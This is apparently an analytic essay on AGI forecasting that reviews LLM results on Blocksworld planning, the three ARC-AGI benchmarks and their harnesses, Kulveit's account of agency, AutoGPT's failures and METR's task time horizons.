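With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Recall could still have helped Gemini, because its reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, and never recognised the rest. If recognition explained its success, the new names should have hurt its performance more in the domains it did not recognise. But its net loss was seven tasks in each group, or 7% of its successes in the recognised domains and 5% in the others. This is good evidence that Gemini was working from the rules.

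The narrow win over Scorpion Maidu is less impressive because it depends on the mix of domains. Gemini gained most of its advantage in two domains with repetitive plans (making sandwiches for children and collecting spanners). Without those two, the planner leads by 181 to 156. It also leads in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one careless push can make the goal unreachable. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the LLMs used far more computation. But the comparison with earlier LLMs matters more for timelines than the comparison with planners, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 could hardly do these tasks.

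### Are the plans any good?

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, which always works but can take more moves than necessary. Finding the shortest plan is generally much harder, because the solver has to establish that no shorter plan exists.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on Blocksworld puzzles in which each tower held at most one of the blocks needed for the goal. The length of the shortest plan is then easy to calculate. Each obstructing block adds two moves, one to unstack it and one to put it down, and each needed block after the first adds two more. In one puzzle, the goal was to put one block on another, with seven blocks on top of the first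 and three on top of the second, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 moves.

Gemini found the shortest plans for some puzzles that required putting more than 100 blocks in a set order. LAMA, a planner that trades plan quality for speed, began to fail or give needlessly long plans at about 25 blocks. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the puzzles, but both planners had only 60 seconds. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini solved about 58% of this set and found the shortest plan for 21%, so many of its valid plans must have been longer than necessary. They nevertheless describe Gemini as tracking the optimum almost perfectly.

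When each tower held two needed blocks, Gemini solved as many puzzles as before, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. It could no longer clear each tower separately, as it could in the original puzzles. The length of its reasoning is also consistent with following a procedure. It used about 47 tokens for each move in the shortest plan, and its failures clustered where the reasoning was longest. So Gemini seems to carry out a good method reliably for hundreds of steps, but is worse at finding one when the parts of a puzzle interact.

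Gemini still found shortest plans when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the puzzles without mentioning blocks, as changes to a graph of nodes and arrows. However, it began to fail on smaller puzzles than it had with the original wording.

### How far should this move a forecast?

In June 2024, eggsyntax gave a 65% probability that the current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, would improve enough to do original AI research, but called the estimate highly uncertain and declined to bet on either side of it. That November, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* raised it to 80%, mainly because of o1-preview's score on Mystery Blocksworld. The probability that LLMs would keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, went from 75% to 100% because they had already improved. Three estimates about reaching the prize-winning score on ARC-AGI rose by 10 to 15 percentage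 points after better results on those puzzles.

A rise from 65% to 80% slightly more than doubles the odds. Whether the puzzles justify that rise depends on why LLMs might have failed at research. The original 35% chance of failure covered a lack of general reasoning and every other obstacle, such as weak agency or an inability to learn on the job. Suppose the new results ruled out a lack of general reasoning and didn't affect the other obstacles. To reach 80%, a lack of general reasoning must have accounted for about 19 of the 35 points, because 65 / (65 + 16) is about 80%. Someone who had given it only 10 points should have moved only to 65 / (65 + 25), or about 72%.

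A nineteen-point revision is believable for someone who had just written a long post about that worry. But o1-preview's results did not rule out the worry, since the model failed nearly half of the Mystery puzzles and most of the large plain ones. The revision therefore looks somewhat too large for the evidence available in November 2024, though Corrêa and colleagues' results have since made it much easier to defend.

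Better Blocksworld scores don't show that models can overcome the other obstacles, because the puzzle leaves most of them out. The prompt describes the whole situation, the rules never change, and a program can check the answer. By contrast, a bookkeeper closing the month's accounts has to find out which receipts are missing and decide when the books are good enough. Automatic checking also makes planning unusually easy to train. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using the output of VAL, a program that checks plans, directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which isn't possible for most office work. Because Blocksworld is so simple, failing it was strong evidence that models lacked something, but passing it is weaker evidence that they lack nothing else.

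One commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* similarly objected that reasoning within toy problems isn't enough to scale to AGI. The commenter argued that people have already turned the world into text for the model, which may be the harder problem. Eggsyntax replied that predicting text well requires a model of the world that produced it, and that sceptics had repeatedly said LLMs would never do something shortly before LLMs did it. That record is a good reason to doubt the next such prediction, but it doesn't show that few obstacles remain. Eggsyntax also made a more modest claim, that o1-preview had overturned the best evidence that LLMs can't reason generally at all. The puzzles support that claim better than they support the post's conclusion that LLMs are likely to scale straight to AGI.

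Eggsyntax later went further in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, which also draws on the writer's own experiments in scientific discovery. It gives an 85% probability that LLMs will contribute meaningfully to AI research and 80% that they will reach AGI. It defines AGI as doing the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of humans, which is slightly stricter than the usual definition. Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or an unexpected shortage of compute. If that assumption has a 75% chance of holding, the overall probability that LLMs reach AGI is 60%, plus the probability that a shortage occurs and they reach it anyway.

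The two figures are also surprisingly close. Any AI that meets this definition of AGI could presumably contribute to AI research, so the figures imply that if LLMs can contribute, they have a 94% chance (80 / 85) of reaching AGI. Solving planning puzzles is not much evidence for that last step, which depends on agency and learning on the job at least as much as on reasoning. Eggsyntax also set no deadline for either outcome, so a forecaster who accepts both figures still needs another basis for estimating when AGI will arrive.

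## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples, whereas a Blocksworld prompt includes every rule. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first set of puzzles in 2019, and for about five years it provided the best-known evidence that LLMs lack general reasoning. He later co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that offers prizes for solving the puzzles and has released two harder versions. By November 2026, the best models scored above 90% on all three versions.

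### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. If we leave out some weights and averages, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

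skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts on the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from the simplest program that does well on the training examples, so it is near zero when the test closely resembles those examples. If two people with the same prior knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, one in 10 hands and the other in 1,000, the first is more intelligent on this definition. Playing well shows little intelligence in someone who grew up playing almost the same game.

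Chollet's criticism of LLMs follows from this. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he describes an LLM as a store of small programs learned from its training data. A prompt makes it fetch a program that fits and run it on the input. It can recombine stored pieces to some extent, but it can't build a new program for a situation unlike anything in the store. A bigger model has more programs, which raises both its skill and its priors, so by his formula it isn't necessarily more intelligent.

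### From grids to games

Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small coloured grids. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, and two to six pairs of input and output grids demonstrate the rule. In one puzzle from the public training set, the inputs show green lines on a black background. In the outputs, the black cells that the lines completely enclose have turned yellow, while cells inside shapes with a gap in their outline stay black. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the whole output, with every cell correct.

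To solve these puzzles, a person only needs to know what an object is, what it means to be inside something, and how to count. Chollet limited the puzzles to this basic knowledge so that people and machines would start with roughly the same relevant knowledge. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say in *ARC-AGI-2* that it tests higher levels of cognitive complexity.

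ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the worked examples with 135 small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win in as few actions as possible. In one maze-like game, the player has to get past guards and moving patrols.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

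This makes the percentages easy to misread. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people solved every game, not that each person would score 100%. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, the score for finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's later analysis compares models with the median player who completed the level, a more lenient standard.

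### How fast the scores rose

Results also depend on which puzzles ARC Prize uses. Anyone can download the public sets, so a model may have trained on them. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private sets unpublished but sends them to companies' servers to test their models, which carries some risk of a leak. The fully private sets are for competition entries that run without internet access. All the scores below come from semi-private sets, and those for ARC-AGI-3 use ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around the model during the test.

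| Date | Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 18% |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% |
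| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

Before reasoning models arrived, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research used ordinary software to help GPT-4o solve many more puzzles. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he had the model write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle. His software ran each program on the worked examples, the model tried to repair the most promising failures, and the software kept the programs that reproduced the outputs. This method solved about half of a set of public puzzles, while GPT-4o on its own solved 9% of the public puzzles.

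GPT-4o could evidently find many of the rules, but only once in thousands of tries, and its programs could be checked quickly against the examples. On Chollet's account of LLMs, the reasoning happened in the search, and GPT-4o only supplied candidates. Greenblatt also found that each doubling of the number of programs added only about 3 percentage points, so going from 50% to 85% would have taken about 12 more doublings, or some 33 million programs per puzzle.

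Six months later, OpenAI's o3 did far better without an outside program to check its guesses. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, but it makes o3's scores harder to compare with GPT-4o's. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance. He thought o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as Greenblatt's software had searched through programs, and could therefore put together a solution that was not in its store.

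On the 400 public puzzles, o3's cheaper setting reportedly cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.52 a puzzle, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The price fell 32-fold and the score improved, although o3's result is for public puzzles and Gemini's is for semi-private ones.

The fall in price may have been much larger, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025), says o3's 75% score cost $200 a puzzle, which probably reflects ARC Prize's later decision to price it like OpenAI's expensive o1-pro. The post adds that Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for $0.49 a puzzle in November 2025. On those figures, the price of the same score fell about 400-fold in 11 months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026),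 a survey of methods for the puzzles, also finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by more than a thousandfold, so forecasters who quote an ARC score should also quote its price.

ARC-AGI-2 briefly restored the gap. Software around the models helped close it, as it had with GPT-4o. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025, a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised its answers had scored 54%, higher than any commercial model on its own, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.5. Within seven months, models passed 54% without such software.

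Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, the blogger Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. The squared penalty explains some of the speed, since halving wasted actions can quadruple a score. But ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, so the rise seems to come mainly from models understanding more of the games.

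### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The games, their rules and the model's weights were the same in both tests.

The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's reasoning they keep between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward written notes but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, it condenses the older part into a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

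OpenAI had identified the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game from scratch at every move. The official harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its text output by a factor of six. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra about five weeks later supported it.

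Astra's score depended more on memory than on how much it reasoned before each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". With the Standard harness and maximum effort, it scored 34 points lower, and the run cost more ($26,098 compared with $23,457). On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it took less than a third of the time and used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

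This is an unusually clear case of unhobbling. Aschenbrenner gave no rule for telling a hobble from a missing ability, but here OpenAI identified the fix using one model, and ARC Prize then applied it to the next model and measured a large gain. Nobody changed the weights, so Astra must already have been able to learn the games.

A harness can also raise a score because the people who wrote it have already done the reasoning. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. People had worked out the strategy for the first game, and it did not transfer. In a July reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accordingly ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings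 available to every customer.

By that rule the 99.9% is legitimate. ARC Prize still says that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, by deciding for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement for a system that has to work on projects too long for any memory to hold. But a person playing these games doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, and OpenAI's models normally keep theirs. The Provider Adapter score therefore better measures whether the product can learn an unfamiliar game, while the Standard score is better for comparing models.

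In a third setup, ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. The model therefore built much of its own scaffolding, which further blurs the boundary between the two. For a forecast, whether such software counts as part of the model matters less than whether a person had to understand the task first, because a firm that needs a person to do that for every new task has not automated the job.

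A trend should only compare scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison in September, which it admits TNW also published, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous for eight weeks.

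In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so these scores are probably not comparable with the 62.7% figure. But they show that models from three companies can now learn nearly all the games. GPT-6.2 also reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

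### Did the goalposts move?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That is stricter than doing most cognitive work as well as most humans, because it covers every skill and requires learning each one efficiently.

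Chollet reviewed the statement before ARC Prize published it, so it is the best recent guide to his position. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he claims that large-scale pre-training has "plateaued on true generalization". This claim is narrower than his earlier ones and leaves room for progress through reasoning training. Afifi-Sabet's October 2026 article, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presented him as still firmly believing that LLMs are a dead end. But the quotation comes from a 2024 podcast recorded before o1-preview existed, and the article's claim that no LLM has come close to beating the benchmark was already out of date.

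The dates are mostly evidence against a reasonable suspicion that each version counts as a test of general intelligence only until a model passes it. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same report as o3's success on the first version, and predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, describes six months of work on ARC-AGI-3 at a time when the best competition entry had solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

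In December 2024, Chollet had written that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new version of the puzzles applies this standard again, so no single version could have shown that AGI had arrived, only that it had not.

In 2019, Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* suggested that people could use a handful of demonstrations to program a human-level ARC solver to do a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike intelligence. He called this highly speculative and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might prove it wrong, which they largely did. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but can do nothing else. So ARC Prize had good reason when it lowered its view of what a high score means. *Definitional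 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, also raises the worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The later versions exposed weaknesses that the earlier ones had missed. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness accounts for some of that difference, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings the model reached only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, which are easier to study. Some smaller models show a similar gap. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples chosen by someone else is evidently a different skill from finding out what to try.

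A harder doubt is how much the models' prior knowledge helps them in the games. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in the game, whereas Chollet's formula also divides by priors. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it had trained on an immense amount of text and perhaps on many similar games. On the older puzzles, ARC Prize had already noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

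An independent test gives similar evidence about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic trained after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic used. The result covers only one model from before Astra, but it is a good reason to treat ARC-AGI-3 scores as an upper estimate of how well models handle novelty.

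ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on action efficiency even after AI could finish the games, but it dropped that prediction after Astra's results proved it wrong. It says it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Those would be valuable benchmarks, but most people find neither easy. If the next version tests them, it will no longer apply Chollet's 2024 standard, and most humans would fail it too. A new set of tasks that ordinary people find easy and Astra's successors fail would be much better evidence that something basic is still missing.

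The most useful result for timelines may be how quickly models mastered each version. They took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, under 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and under six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. The times shrank partly because the benchmark became famous, and companies now work on each version as soon as it appears. Still, a forecaster who had treated each failure as a sign that LLMs needed a new learning method would have been wrong three times, at shorter and shorter intervals. The series doesn't test work without fixed rules or a definite end. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

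## Agency: pursuing a goal over many steps

Playing an ARC-AGI-3 game takes some agency, because the player must act, watch the result and adjust. A research project takes far more, since it can last months and change direction several times. In 2023, many people saw LLMs as passive predictors of text, which would make agency a missing ingredient. Jan Kulveit explained what such a predictor lacked and how developers might supply it. A rival explanation for why LLMs failed at long tasks is that they could already pursue goals but made too many mistakes to finish.

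### Predictors and agents

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit, 2023) borrows from active inference, a theory that the brain predicts sensory input and keeps its prediction errors small. A woman who expects to be warm but feels cold can reduce the error by changing her expectation or by putting on a coat. A pure predictor can only change its expectations, whereas an agent can also act to change what it observes. In people, some expectations are so fixed that they work like desires, which is why the woman puts on the coat instead of getting used to the cold.

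During pre-training, GPT resembles the pure predictor, since its weights change to fit a fixed text. But once people use the model, its output affects the world, because they carry out plans it has written, copy its text onto web pages and connect it to other software. Kulveit therefore located the gap in GPT's inability to perceive the effects of its actions. He called this an open loop, because developers trained a new model only about once a year, on old data, so little of what one version caused reached the next.

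He also described how the loop could close without anyone intending it. Suppose GPT finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If that model comes up with the same explanation, training reinforces it, because the explanation now predicts what people write. The model's output has made the world more like its predictions, although nobody gave it a goal.

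Kulveit listed four ways to close the loop, and developers have taken them up to different degrees.

- **Faster memory, such as internet access.** Developers have adopted this widely. Agents now search the web, run commands, read the results and keep notes.
- **Fine-tuning.** Developers have adopted this too, most importantly as reinforcement learning in which a model acts in a software environment and the outcome determines its reward.
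- **More similarity between successive models**, so that a new model can recognise its predecessors' text as its own. No developer is known to pursue this for its own sake.
- **Continuous learning from live data.** Ordinary products still don't do this, because their weights stay fixed after release.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) counted web search and in-context learning as only minimal versions of a closed loop, because what the model learns that way need not reach its later training. They called a loop tighter when it runs faster, when the next model keeps more of the earlier model's weights, and when the model's own interactions make up more of its training data. They expected companies to tighten the loop because customers want models that adapt quickly and work independently.

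On this account, LLMs' passivity is a matter of degree. Kulveit noted that whether the loop is closed depends on both the model and the world around it, so engineers can do much of the work of closing it outside the model. Agency therefore looks easier to add than general reasoning, although the first popular attempt to add it went badly.

### Why AutoGPT disappointed

In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT gave GPT-4 feedback on its actions within a single task. The program carried out the actions the model chose and put the results into the next prompt. It still seldom finished anything substantial, and eggsyntax suspected that the cause was trouble with planning and novelty.

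Transcripts that METR examined suggest a more mundane problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorted by cause 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model from 2024.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
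| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that had just failed, even though the evidence of the failure was in its prompt. Poor planning accounted for only 4 of the 31 failures. METR used its own scaffolding instead of AutoGPT, but both ran on models from the same family, so the same problem probably explains much of AutoGPT's reputation.

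A text predictor might well behave like this, because if a prompt contains the same failed command three times, a fourth repetition is a fairly likely continuation. GPT-4 had learned mostly from text written by people and had little practice recovering from its own mistakes. AutoGPT gave it feedback but didn't train it to use that feedback.

Reinforcement learning on tool use supplies that practice. Developers give a model a task, a computer and a program that checks the result. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the choices it made in the successful ones. The model gets no reward if it keeps repeating a broken command, but it sometimes succeeds if it reads the error message and tries something else, so it gradually learns to recover from mistakes. In Kulveit's terms, the consequences of the model's actions have become part of its training.

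The comparison between GPT-4 and o1 can't isolate this effect, because the two models differ in other ways and o1's failures were on harder tasks. o1 also stopped too early in half of its failures, so it still lacked persistence. But later agents did improve. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, an essay by a researcher who studies the reliability of AI agents, reported in March 2026 that OpenClaw, a program for running agents, worked. Models could answer emails, post on social media and find their way through clumsy business software, none of which had been feasible six months earlier. The author found them extremely slow, and one agent lost a game of noughts and crosses that it had set up on an online whiteboard.

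AutoGPT's failure therefore revealed a real gap in LLMs' abilities, which scaffolding alone did not close. Developers closed much of it with reinforcement learning, a decades-old method that they were using to make LLMs better agents within about two years of AutoGPT. LLMs were poor agents in 2023, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that good ones were far away.

### The arithmetic of unreliable steps

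Agents may also have failed simply because long tasks offer more chances to go wrong, as in Douglas and Bricken's example, where 95% success per step gives only 46% over 15 steps. The same arithmetic gives the longest task an agent can complete half the time. If its error rate per step is e, that length is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69 ÷ e steps.

An error rate of 5% gives about 13.5 steps, 2.5% gives 27, and 1.25% gives 55. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the feasible length. After eight halvings, the agent could complete about 3,500 steps, although its accuracy on any one step would have risen only from 95% to about 99.98%. The last few halvings would make a large difference to customers who assign whole projects, but those who ask single questions would hardly notice them.

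On this view, agents could progress from minutes of work to weeks without any new ingredient, as long as their error rates kept falling. However, the calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. Learning to repair half its mistakes lengthens the tasks an agent can complete exactly as much as learning to make half as many, because either change halves the rate of uncorrected mistakes. A forecaster can't tell from final success rates which of the two has happened.

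### METR's time horizons

Since 2025, METR has measured the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It gives agents software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. A task's length is the average time (geometric mean) taken by the people who succeeded, or an expert's estimate if METR has no usable timings. In the suite that Kwa and colleagues used, the shortest tasks take people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

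METR then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, so a long horizon does not measure stamina at repetitive work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been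 tried.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
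| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five figures are from METR (2026), which expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks that January. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat. The Opus 4.6 figure is from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The Mythos figure is from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

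GPT-4's short time horizon helps to explain why AutoGPT struggled. Users gave the program projects that would take a person hours, but GPT-4 could do only about half of the tasks that take a person three or four minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. METR's enlarged suite gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (growth of about 3.6 times a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7 times) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17 times), so forecasts based on the horizon depend on which period's trend they extend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

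The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people's times differ. Such errors mostly shift all the models' horizons together, so they have little effect on the doubling time.

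Another problem is that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer for people. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 30 minutes nine months later. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from models moving through the range where difficulty barely rose. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially, and their result doesn't diminish the gains beyond 30 minutes.

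### The limits of the measurements

METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its estimate for Mythos is in that range. The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of them and estimated the length of the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the suite would give much the same result whether the model's horizon was 20 hours or 50.

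METR responded in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

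This pattern is consistent with agents having improved after AutoGPT because of reinforcement learning, which works best when results can be checked automatically. An agent can practise recovering from a failed command thousands of times a day, more often than it can practise choosing a good research direction.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's data also make it possible to test whether small independent errors explain why agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

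chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Since this holds for every agent, the 80% horizon should always be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon.

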